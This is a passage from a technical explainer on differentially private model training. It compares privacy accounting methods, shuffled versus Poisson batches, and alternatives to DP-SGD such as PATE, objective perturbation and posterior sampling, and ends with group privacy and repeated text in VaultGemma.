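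D_a(P‖Q) = 1/(a − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^a].

This is K(λ)/λ with a = λ + 1, so the 10,000 steps above have a divergence of about 0.65 at order 20. Che and Xu (2026) explain in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that orders near 1 measure something close to the average loss, while high orders give more weight to the worst cases. Divergences of the same order add up over the steps, and the accountant then converts the total to ε and δ.

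That conversion loses some precision. A newer type of accountant tracks the whole privacy loss distribution, meaning the probability of each size of loss. The total loss is the sum of one draw per step, and software can calculate its distribution quickly with the fast Fourier transform. The software has to divide the possible losses into small intervals, but it can round them up or down to get upper and lower limits on the true ε.

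The table shows what each method gives for the run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps.

| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Basic composition without amplification | about 14,000 |
| Basic composition with amplification | about 220 |
| Strong composition with amplification | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Privacy loss distribution | about 0.95 |

After so many small steps, the total privacy loss closely follows a bell curve, so the run is nearly equivalent to the guessing game with μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), which is 0.25 here. If every step used the whole dataset, μ would be √T/σ, or 25. Random batches therefore provide almost all the protection in this example.

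### Poisson proofs and shuffled code

The last four rows of the table assume Poisson subsampling, but most training code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Fetching random records from a large dataset is slow, and much of the software runs best when every batch has the same size. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) adds that shuffling is already standard in non-private training, so developers can add clipping and noise to existing code. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled their data but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many developers have since shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson subsampling.

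*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this figure can be far too low. It compared the two kinds of batches over one epoch of 10,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise multiplier σ | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, training on the data in a fixed order known to the attacker gives an ε of 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy.

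Fixed batch sizes cause the problem, because the other records can reveal where to look for Mr X. In Chua and colleagues' example, his gradient is 1 and everyone else's is −1. Under zero-out adjacency, a null record with zero gradient takes his place if he is absent. The batch containing his place has a sum higher than the other batches' by 2 if he took part and by 1 if he didn't. The attacker has to tell 2 from 1, and the other 9,999 batches have sums too low to be easily confused with that one. With Poisson subsampling, if he is absent, no batch sum shows where he would have been. The attacker has to look for a batch that is higher by 1, and noise can produce that increase in any of the 10,000 batches.

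Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, found that shuffling often needs much more noise than Poisson subsampling for the same guarantee, even when training runs for several epochs and the data is reshuffled before each one. When the target ε is large, shuffling needs less noise, partly because Poisson subsampling can use the same record several times in an epoch. Che and Xu report leakage of up to four times the stated guarantee in audits.

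Nobody has an exact method for calculating the ε of shuffled training. A developer can always use the ε for a fixed order as an upper bound, because shuffling never makes privacy worse. For 100 epochs at σ = 4, this gives μ = √100/4 = 2.5, or an ε of about 13 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The true value may be much lower, but the moments accountant's 1.26 is unproven if the code shuffles.

### The size of the dataset

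Even with Poisson subsampling, the code can differ from the proof in how it divides the noisy sum. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that the usual divisor, qN, depends on the number of records, which is secret under add-or-remove adjacency. With 1,000 records and a million weights, adding Mr X's record reduces the noise level in the update by 0.1%. An attacker who knows the other gradients can measure that level to within about 0.07%, so a single step gives a useful clue about whether his record was included. With a million records, the change is 1,000 times smaller and one step reveals almost nothing.

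Recent versions of Opacus round qN down to a whole number, so adding one record usually leaves the divisor unchanged. But if the extra record raises the divisor from 100 to 101, the noise shrinks by 1%. Wang and colleagues therefore reject an earlier suggestion that rounding is harmless for large datasets. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a constant divisor without using the data, or by treating the dataset's size as public and guaranteeing privacy only under zero-out adjacency.

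### Batches that fit the proof

Chua and colleagues also showed how to use Poisson subsampling with a fixed batch size. They set a maximum size B, drop records at random from any batch that exceeds it, and fill smaller batches with dummy records that have no weight. Dropping records breaks the standard proof, but they cover this by adding

T · (1 + e^ε) · P[a batch exceeds B]

to δ. If the expected size is 1,000 and B is 1,300, this adds less than 2 × 10⁻¹² over 10,000 steps at ε = 8. They built these batches for a dataset of about 46 million advertising records by spreading the work over many machines. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends the analysis to attackers who can see how many records a batch contains, and uses dummy records to hide the true count.

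Balls-and-bins sampling is closer to shuffling. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) put each record into one of the epoch's T batches at random, independently of the others. Every record appears exactly once, whereas one epoch of Poisson subsampling misses about 37% of them. Because batch sizes vary, nobody can work out which batch Mr X's record would be in from where the other records are. They found that, at practical settings, privacy was similar to or better than with Poisson subsampling, and models learned about as well as with shuffling at the same σ.

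Random allocation generalizes this by using each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t. To use every record five times, a developer can randomly choose one step per record in each of five epochs, or five steps per record from the whole run. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) treats these as different schemes. In the second, a record may miss some epochs.

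Che and Xu proved that reusing Poisson accountants for these schemes is only partly safe. Under Poisson subsampling, training may never use Mr X's record, so over one epoch no result can lower the odds that he was in the dataset to less than about 0.37 times their earlier value. Random allocation always uses his record, so an attacker can become more confident that he was absent than under Poisson subsampling. A Poisson privacy loss distribution can therefore understate the loss. Poisson Rényi limits on how visible his presence is also hold for random allocation, but only at whole-number orders of 2 or more.

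Developers can instead use an accountant designed for random allocation, and *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) presents a faster one. The calculation is harder than ordinary composition because the attacker doesn't know which step used the record, and so must add the likelihood ratios of all possible steps rather than their logarithms.

### Correlated noise

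DP-FTRL, a variant of DP-SGD, doesn't need random batches. In DP-SGD with a constant learning rate, the weights depend on the running total of the noisy gradients, so the noise builds up. If each step adds independent noise with standard deviation s, the total noise after 10,000 steps has standard deviation 100s. DP-FTRL correlates the noise across steps so that later noise cancels some of the earlier noise.

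A binary tree is one way to do this. The algorithm adds fresh noise to the sum of each single step, each pair of steps, each group of four, and so on. To get the total after seven steps, it adds the noisy sums for steps 1–4, steps 5–6 and step 7, so the total contains three draws of noise instead of seven. Over 10,000 steps, a record used in one step affects at most 14 of these sums, so each sum needs √14 times as much noise for the same guarantee. But no running total combines more than 13 sums, so its noise is at most √(14 × 13) · s, or about 13.5s.

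This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the exact order of the data, as long as each record is used only once. Reusing a record requires more noise. DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling can do better where amplification is strong, but Chua and colleagues suggest that DP-FTRL may compare more favourably once shuffled training is evaluated at its true ε. Researchers have combined correlated noise with balls-and-bins sampling to get the benefits of both. Che and Xu's results for such combinations assume that a record's gradients are fixed in advance, but in real training they depend on earlier steps.

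### A minimum amount of noise

However good the accountant, there is a limit to how little noise a private run can use. Ertan and van Dijk proved that one shuffled epoch of M steps must satisfy at least one of two conditions. Either the noise multiplier is large enough,

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the trade-off curve is far from the straight line for random guessing. The greatest distance between the curve and the line, κ, is then at least

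κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

For M = 10,000, the conditions are σ ≥ 0.233 or κ ≥ 0.32. The largest possible κ is 0.71, for a model that reveals membership with certainty. With κ = 0.32, some attack has false positive and false negative rates that add up to about 55%, compared with 100% for guessing.

The proof uses an attack. At each step, the attacker isolates Mr X's possible contribution, as in the analysis of a single step. In units of C, each measurement is noise with standard deviation σ, plus 1 at the step that used his record. The attacker answers "in" if any of the 10,000 measurements exceeds 1. At σ = 0.233, this happens in about 8% of runs without his record. With his record, the measurement at the step that used it exceeds 1 half the time, and the attacker answers "in" in about 54% of runs. With less noise, false alarms become rarer.

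The minimum falls very slowly as training gets longer, and is still about 0.17 for a run of 23 million steps. It also applies to balls-and-bins sampling, and to Poisson subsampling with κ reduced by about a third. Ertan and van Dijk show that accuracy can suffer badly even at this noise level, particularly with small batches.

Meeting the minimum doesn't make training private. For a standard set of 50,000 small photographs and batches of 128, the minimum is σ = 0.29. With that much noise, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25, so a developer who wants a single-digit ε needs more. The theorem covers only one epoch, and how κ grows over several is an open question.

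### When the attacker sees only the final model

Ertan and van Dijk's attacker sees the noisy update from every step, as does the attacker in all the accounting methods above. This can be realistic in federated learning, where the server sends intermediate models to many devices. But a company that trains a model on its own computers usually releases only the final weights, and the noise from later steps might then hide what earlier steps revealed.

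For some simple models, the total privacy loss provably levels off as training continues. This happens when the loss function is strongly convex and also smooth, meaning that it never curves too sharply. The loss functions of neural networks don't meet these conditions.

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, found an exact answer for linear losses, where a record's gradient is the same at every step. The final weights then depend only on how many times training used the record and on the sum of all the noise. In the worst case, the attacker must distinguish

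Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where Binomial(T, q) is the number of times training used the record. In Chua and colleagues' example with 10,000 steps and σ = 0.5, this reduces the ε for Poisson subsampling from almost 2 to about 0.07, because a single use of the record has to stand out against the noise from the whole run. In Abadi and colleagues' example with σ = 4, it makes almost no difference. With so much noise, no single step reveals much, so an attacker who sees them all can do little better than add them up.

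Steinke and colleagues suggest using the linear formula as a rough estimate for neural networks too. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model from Google, on a dataset of conversations:

| Batch size | Standard ε | ε from the linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 |

The researchers' attacks on the final models showed only that ε was at least about 2 in each case. These results are consistent with the linear formula, but a stronger attack might show that ε is higher than the formula predicts. The researchers also built artificial examples where the formula underestimates ε.

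Annamalai proved that no improvement can hold for every loss function. He designed a loss that computes how strongly each step's result suggests that Mr X's data was used, and stores the running total in the weights. The final model then reveals as much about him as all the steps together, and in experiments the leakage matched the standard ε. No one would train a real model with this loss, but clipping and noise are supposed to protect Mr X whatever the loss.

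Proofs for ordinary neural networks would therefore need an assumption that rules out such cases. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) suggests that batch size may matter. Its worst-case examples show no benefit from hiding the intermediate steps when batches are large relative to the noise, but do not rule out a benefit when batches are small. Until someone proves such a benefit, a developer who trains a neural network has to report the same ε whether the intermediate weights are public or deleted.

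## Can training be differentially private without clipping gradients or adding noise to them?

Yes, because the definition only restricts how much one record may change the probabilities of different models. Several methods meet it without clipping gradients or adding noise to them as DP-SGD does, but each must still limit one record's influence and use enough randomness to hide what remains.

| Method | What limits one record's influence | Where the randomness comes from |
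|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Clipping each gradient | Noise at every step |
| Output perturbation | A convex loss with a limited slope | Noise added to the finished weights |
| Objective perturbation | The same, plus a limit on curvature | A random term in the loss |
| Posterior sampling | A limit on how much one record can favour one model over another | The choice of model |
| PATE | Each record reaches only one of many models | Noise in a vote among the models |
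| Bounded-gradient networks | Limits on the weights and inputs | Noise at every step |

### Adding noise to the finished model

Output perturbation trains a model in the ordinary way and adds noise once, to the final weights. This requires a limit on how far one record can move those weights. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) proved such a limit for convex (bowl-shaped) losses in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, but nobody has one for neural networks.

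Suppose two training runs go through the same patients in the same order, except that one run has Mr X's record and the other has a substitute. On a smooth convex loss, with a small enough learning rate η, a step that uses the same record in both runs never pushes their weights further apart. Only the step with the differing record can do that. If no gradient is longer than L (the Lipschitz constant of the loss), each run moves by at most Lη in that step, so the gap grows by at most 2Lη. This happens once in each pass through the data, and after k passes the sensitivity is at most

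2kLη.

Averaging the gradients over batches of b records divides this by b.

For logistic regression, the gradient on a record is the prediction error times the patient's features. The error is never more than 1, so if the hospital scales every patient's features to a length of at most 1, then L = 1 and the gradients don't need clipping. Scaling the features would not be enough for the hospital's model of the length of stay, because squared error allows gradients of any length.

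Suppose the hospital uses logistic regression with 100 weights to predict which patients will be readmitted. Training makes 10 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 50. The sensitivity is 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.04. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 3.73 times the sensitivity, or about 0.15 per weight. With batches of one record, the standard deviation would be 7.5, which is probably too much for the model to be useful.

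The hospital could also get pure privacy, with δ = 0, by drawing noise whose probability falls exponentially with its length. But the average length of that noise grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the average length of Gaussian noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 100 weights, the noise for pure privacy has an average length of 4, compared with about 1.5 for Gaussian noise.

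The sensitivity bound holds for every order of the records, so it covers ordinary shuffled training. The hospital doesn't need Poisson subsampling or a privacy accountant, because it releases only one noisy result.

More passes require more noise, unless the loss is strongly convex. Each step then brings the two runs closer together, and with a suitably decreasing learning rate the sensitivity is at most 2L/(γn) for any number of passes, where n is the number of records and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The hospital can make its loss strongly convex by adding a penalty on large weights, called a regulariser. With 10,000 patients, γ = 0.01 and weights limited to a length of 10, L rises to 1.1 and the sensitivity is 0.022.

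Wu and colleagues built this method into a database system with almost no changes to the training code and no noticeable slowdown. It reached up to four times the accuracy of two earlier methods that add noise at every step. Those methods predate the moments accountant, so the comparison is weak evidence about DP-SGD as developers use it now. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) argues for adding noise to the gradients even when the loss is convex. Doing so requires only a limit on the size of the gradients, which clipping can supply, whereas the sensitivity of a finished model also depends on the curvature of the loss.

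### Adding noise to the loss

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed changing the problem instead of the answer. Their method, objective perturbation, draws a random vector b and finds the weights w that minimize

average loss + Λ · regulariser + (b · w)/n.

The last term tilts the loss in a random direction, which moves its minimum. The developer then minimizes the tilted loss without adding more noise.

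The proof works backwards from the published model w to the random vector b that produced it. The gradient of the tilted loss is zero at its minimum, so for a given dataset exactly one b could have produced w. Replacing Mr X's record changes the b needed to produce the same w, but if no record's gradient is longer than 1, the two vectors differ by at most 2. Chaudhuri and colleagues draw b with probability density proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), so this difference changes the density by a factor of at most e^(ε′).

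Mr X's record also changes the curvature of the loss, which affects how tightly the possible models are packed together. This adds a factor of at most (1 + c/(nΛ))², where c is the largest curvature that one record can contribute. The method therefore sets ε′ slightly below the target ε. For logistic regression, c is 1/4, so with 10,000 patients and Λ = 0.01 the correction is 0.005, and a target of ε = 1 gives ε′ = 0.995.

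With the same settings and 100 weights, output perturbation would add noise with an average length of 2. Objective perturbation can move the weights about as far, but only in directions where the regulariser provides all the curvature. If the patients' data make the objective's curvature five times as large in some direction, the same random linear term moves the minimum only a fifth as far. The noise in the weights is therefore smaller in the directions where the data determine them most precisely. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiments on demographic and benchmark data, objective perturbation was generally more accurate than output perturbation.

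The drawback is that the privacy proof requires more conditions. The loss must be convex and have a second derivative, which rules out the standard loss for support vector machines unless the developer smooths its corner. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, while real software stops slightly short of it. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so the one-to-one link between b and the model no longer holds. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) improves the privacy accounting with Gaussian noise and Rényi differential privacy, but it still covers only linear models.

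### Choosing a model at random

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, adds no noise to any number. It gives every possible output a score based on the data, then picks one with probability proportional to

e^(ε · score / (2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one record can change any score. Replacing a record changes each exponential by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the exponentials, which turns them into probabilities, changes by at most the same factor, so the total is e^ε.

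Suppose the hospital tests three models from an outside supplier on 100 patients, and they get 90, 85 and 60 predictions right. One patient can change each score by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the hospital picks the best model 92% of the time, the second 8% of the time and the worst about once in 3.5 million selections. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the same mechanism to choose training settings privately.

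One way to apply this to training itself is Bayesian analysis, which gives every possible model a probability, called the posterior, that is higher for models that fit the data well. Drawing one model from the posterior is an instance of the exponential mechanism, with the model's log-likelihood as the score. Wang, Fienberg and Smola proved in *Privacy for Free* (2015) that if the log-likelihood of a record always lies between −B and B, one draw satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 4B. *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) gives a bound that is often tighter. If no model makes one possible record more than r times as likely as another, ε is at most 2 ln r.

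For example, suppose the hospital wants to estimate the readmission rate and considers only rates between 10% and 90%. Neither outcome can then be more than nine times as likely as the other, so ε is at most 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, compared with 9.2 from the first bound. Mr X's influence is limited here because the range of models is limited. If the hospital allowed every rate from 0 to 100%, r and ε would have no limit.

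This privacy reduces accuracy. With plenty of data, a single draw from the posterior has twice the variance of the best estimate. Each further draw adds another 4.4 to ε, so the hospital can't average many draws to recover the lost accuracy. To get a smaller ε, it can multiply every log-likelihood by a number below 1, which flattens the posterior. Reaching ε = 1 requires a multiplier of less than a quarter, which raises the variance to 5.4 times that of the best estimate.

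For complex models, nobody can draw from the posterior exactly, so developers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes many small random steps until its position roughly follows the posterior. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) shows that if drawing from the posterior satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and the chain's probability for any set of models differs from the posterior's by at most β, then drawing from the chain satisfies (ε, δ + β(1 + e^ε))-differential privacy. At ε = 4.4, keeping the addition to δ below 10⁻⁶ requires β to be about 10⁻⁸ or less for every dataset, which is hard to prove for a neural network.

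They also show that the posterior has to be private. If it isn't, a chain that converges to it must eventually break the guarantee, so running the sampler for longer makes privacy worse. They warn that, unless carefully designed, posteriors can violate the definition even at large ε and δ. Some samplers for large models add Gaussian noise to the gradients so that privacy doesn't rely on convergence, which makes the proof much like the one for DP-SGD.

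### Voting among separate models

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, works with any kind of model, including deep networks. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, describe it as follows:

1. Split the private records into many separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each part in the ordinary way.
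2. Take a public example without a label and let every teacher vote for one.
3. Add random noise to the number of votes for each label and reveal only the winner.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public examples, then use them to train a new model, the student.
5. Publish the student and keep the teachers secret.

Mr X's record is in only one part, so it can change only one teacher. The proof holds even if his record changes that teacher completely, because each teacher has only one vote. Without noise, that vote could still decide a tie and reveal his presence. The student's training doesn't use his record directly, so it counts as post-processing.

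The main experiments used 250 teachers and drew the noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve with wider tails than a bell curve) with a scale of 20 votes. Each revealed label has an ε of 0.1. If 200 teachers vote for "7" and 50 for "1", the noise puts "1" ahead about 0.1% of the time. If the votes are 126 to 124, the noise puts "1" ahead 48% of the time, which hides the effect of any one teacher.

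Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives two values of ε for each student, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and 10⁻⁶ for SVHN.

| Dataset | Labels revealed | ε for any votes | ε for the actual votes | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 5.80 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
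| SVHN | 1,000 | about 26 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

These were the best private results on both datasets in 2016. On MNIST, DP-SGD had reached 97% at ε = 8. The student also did much better on MNIST than its teachers, which averaged 84%, and their noisy vote, which was right 93% of the time. It did better because it learned from about 9,000 public images, although the teachers labeled only 100 of them.

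The headline values of ε, 2.04 and 8.19, are lower because most votes were nearly unanimous. In such a vote, the same label almost always wins with or without Mr X's record, so releasing that label adds little to ε. But these values depend on how the teachers voted, and so on the private data. They don't meet the definition's requirement to cover every pair of adjacent datasets, and only the larger figures are guarantees for any dataset. Publishing the lower values can also leak information. Papernot and colleagues explain how to release a noisy version of ε instead, but they report the exact values.

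PATE also requires public examples that resemble the private ones, and enough private records to train hundreds of useful teachers. It suits tasks with a few possible labels better than text generation, where each token has tens of thousands of possible values.

### Building networks with bounded gradients

Other methods add noise at every step but don't clip. In *DP-SGD without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues build networks in which the gradient on any possible record has a known maximum length. They require a loss with a bounded slope and inputs of bounded size, and after every step they adjust the weights so that no layer can stretch differences between its inputs by more than a fixed factor K.

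The software can then calculate the limit on each layer's gradient without looking at the data. It works forwards through the network to find the largest signal that can reach each layer, and backwards to find the strongest effect that each layer can have on the loss. The product of these two values is the limit for that layer, and the software uses it to set the amount of noise.

The choice of K matters because the factors multiply from layer to layer. With 20 layers, K = 2 could make the limit about a million times larger, and the noise would have to grow by the same factor. With K = 0.5, the input would have almost no effect on the output, and the network would barely learn. Béthune and colleagues therefore use K = 1. Even then, real gradients can be much shorter than the limit, which makes the noise larger than necessary. They reduce this problem by using layers that preserve the gradient's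 length as it passes back through the network.

These networks avoid the bias that clipping causes, and training them doesn't require computing a separate gradient for each record. However, Béthune and colleagues calculated ε for Poisson subsampling when their experiments shuffled the data, so their reported values, like many DP-SGD results, assume a sampling method that the code didn't use.

Weight clipping is a similar idea. In *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, Barczewski and Ramon (2023) limit the length of each layer's weights and recalculate the largest possible gradient at every step. Smaller weights lower this maximum, so training needs less noise. The recalculation is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget. The paper reports better accuracy than existing methods on several popular datasets. Because the method restricts the model instead of the gradients, it excludes models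 with large weights.

Neither method applies to an ordinary deep network without modification. Barczewski and Ramon note that the slope of such a network's loss typically has no upper limit.

### Noisy training without clipping

Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2024) proved in *Differential Privacy of Noisy (S)GD under Heavy-Tailed Perturbations* that noisy gradient descent can be differentially private without clipping the gradients or weights, even when the gradients are unbounded. The noise can be Gaussian or come from a distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. Under their conditions, training on n records satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ of order (log n)/n, however many steps it takes.

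The proof has two main conditions. Let g(w, x) be the gradient on record x at weights w. The first, pseudo-Lipschitz continuity, limits how fast gradients can change:

‖g(w, x) − g(w′, x′)‖ ≤ K₁‖w − w′‖ + K₂‖x − x′‖ · (‖w‖ + ‖w′‖ + 1).

Replacing a record can therefore change the gradient more when the weights are large. The second condition, dissipativity, keeps the weights from staying large:

(g(w, x) − g(w′, x)) · (w − w′) ≥ m‖w − w′‖² − K.

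When two sets of weights are far apart, gradient descent pulls them together. This pull and the noise make the effect of any one record fade gradually during training. The proof also assumes that no two possible records are more than a fixed distance apart and that the learning rate is small enough.

Linear and logistic regression with a regulariser meet these conditions if the data are bounded, and Şimşekli and colleagues cite some networks with one hidden layer that are dissipative. They don't show that any modern deep network meets both main conditions, and a small example suggests why this is difficult. If a network predicts w₁w₂x and its loss is half the squared error, the gradient for w₁ is (w₁w₂x − y)w₂x. When both weights grow together, this gradient grows with their cube, but the first condition allows it to grow only in proportion to them. The second condition fails too, because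 when w₂ = 0 the gradient for w₁ is zero however large w₁ becomes, so nothing pulls w₁ back.

Deep networks can meet some of the theorem's other conditions, but it still doesn't cover them because they fail the two main ones. Image data are bounded because each pixel has a maximum value. With random batches, the theorem also requires either a large enough batch, which may have to include nearly the whole dataset, or a "universal stable point", a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero for every possible record. Many networks without bias terms have such a point where all the weights are zero.

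The guarantee alone also can't rule out occasionally exposing a record in full. It limits a membership test's true positive rate to at most δ above its false positive rate, but publishing one random record in full satisfies (0, 1/n)-differential privacy. The theorem's δ is on the order of (log n)/n, which with a million records is about 14 times 1/n, before including the theorem's constants. In the experiments, which used models with 10 features, δ was 0.1 for 30,000 records and 0.25 for 100,000, both far above 1/n.

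### Changing the definition

Some methods need less noise because they give a different guarantee. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy assumes that the secret comes from a known distribution, and limits how much an attacker can learn about it from the output on average. The noise depends on how much the output varies across possible secrets, not on the worst case.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) applies this to a language model. It fine-tunes a version of GPT-2 on each of 128 overlapping subsets of the private text, with each record in exactly half of them. The secret is which subset is the real one. All 128 versions vote on each token, and when they agree, the system adds no noise, because the token reveals nothing about the secret. PATE has to add noise even to a unanimous vote, since the same procedure must also protect datasets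 where the vote is close.

The system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and an attacker guessing whether a record was in the real subset would be right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens. But this limit assumes the attacker starts with no idea which subset is real, while the attacker in differential privacy knows about all the other records. If the subsets are random, someone who knows whether about ten other records were included can usually work out which subset is real, and so whether it contains Mr X's record.

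The promise doesn't cover the text itself either. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some of the models memorize a planted string. At a setting where membership inference did no better than chance, the system still produced the string, at about the same rate whether or not the real subset's model had memorized it. Seeing the string therefore revealed almost nothing about the secret subset, but anyone could still read the string. If a long random string appeared in only one record, differential privacy with a small ε and δ would make the system very unlikely to produce it, as with the nine-digit patient number.

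Other definitions rely on the attacker's uncertainty about the data. *Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2025) assumes the attacker knows how likely each person is to have some property, but not who has it. Suppose each of 10,000 patients independently has a 10% chance of having a disease. The number of cases then has a standard deviation of 30, and any one patient can change it by at most 1. Uncertainty about the other patients hides that patient from this attacker about as well as added noise would, so a hospital can publish the exact count.

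This protection disappears if the attacker knows the other patients' diagnoses. Breutigam and Reischuk note that differential privacy corresponds to the extreme case, where the attacker knows every entry but one. A second exact count can also remove the protection. If the hospital publishes the number of cases both including and excluding Mr X, subtracting one from the other cancels the uncertainty about everyone else, as in the differencing attack. Independent noise on each count would leave some uncertainty. Breutigam and Reischuk analyse only single questions and leave repeated ones for later work.

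### What private training always needs

Training can therefore be differentially private without clipping gradients or adding noise to them. Output and objective perturbation need no clipping, and exact posterior sampling needs neither clipping nor added noise. But every method that meets the original definition needs both a proven limit on one record's influence and randomness matched to that limit, as the example of Mr X's 12-day stay showed.

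There are fewer options for deep networks. The developer can clip gradients, restrict the network so that its gradients have a known limit, or divide the records among teacher models and find public data for a student model. All three options still require adding calibrated noise somewhere.

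## What does the guarantee leave unprotected?

If a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that Mr X smokes may raise his premiums. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, and Dwork and Roth explain that it isn't meant to. The study would have reached the same conclusion without Mr X's record, so the insurer could raise his premiums whether or not he took part. The finding may also help him if it persuades him to stop smoking.

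A model can therefore reveal something sensitive about a person without breaking the guarantee. If the hospital's model can predict heart disease from age and medication, anyone who knows these facts about Mr X can use it to guess his diagnosis. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* contrasts a general pattern, such as more heart disease among smokers, with a fact about one patient, such as "Jane Smith has heart disease". Private training lets the model learn the pattern but limits how much Jane Smith's record can affect the model.

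The difference is less clear when several records contain the same information. If five of Mr X's relatives are in the data, the model may learn about a hereditary disease in the family without using his record. The guarantee limits the effect of each relative's record, but their combined effect can be much larger.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one privacy unit at a time, and the table shows some common choices.

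| Privacy unit | What one record includes | Who or what gets a weaker guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A fixed number of tokens | A long document, or a text that appears more than once |
| Document | One whole document | Someone who wrote several documents |
| Device | Everything on one phone | Someone with two phones |
| User for a limited period | Everything a person contributed in, say, six months | Someone who contributed for years |
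| User | Everything one person contributed | Someone whom other people write about |

Ponomareva and colleagues give examples of two of these units. Google trained a Spanish model for its phone keyboard with ε = 8.9 per device, and Microsoft has described using ε = 4 for everything a user contributes in six months. Someone with two phones has an ε of 17.8 under Google's guarantee, and someone who contributes data in four of Microsoft's six-month periods has an ε of 16.

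These figures come from group privacy, which extends the guarantee from one record to k records. Remove the k records one at a time, and let pᵢ be the probability of an outcome in S after i removals. Applying the definition at each removal gives

p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ.

Adding up the terms in the last bracket shows that k records together have a guarantee of

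kε and δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) states the same formula, and k = 2 gives the earlier conversion to replace adjacency.

### A text that appears seven times

Google's language model VaultGemma has a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), its developers sampled documents from many sources and could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For a short text that appears in seven sequences, ε is therefore 14, and δ is

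1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ · (e¹⁴ − 1)/(e² − 1) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The next table shows what this means for a secret in the text. The last two columns give the highest chance that an attacker could extract the secret, based on the earlier limit for a patient's nine-digit number.

| Copies | ε | δ | Random nine-digit number | Random four-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 1,350 |
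| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 180 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 25 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 800 | No useful limit |

The guarantee is weaker still for long documents. A document of 3,000 tokens takes up at least three sequences, so seven copies take up at least 21, which raises ε to 42. If several websites carry the same text, each page may also count as a separate document.

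A strict maximum on copies of a document is much more useful than a low average. *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) shows that when the number of copies is random, a guarantee for up to r copies must add the probability of more than r copies to δ. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the document has a 1.9% chance of appearing more than three times. To get this chance below 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee has to allow for 12 copies.

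All these figures are upper limits, so the weak guarantee for repeated text doesn't mean that VaultGemma reveals such text. Google's team found no memorized text when it tested about a million training samples.

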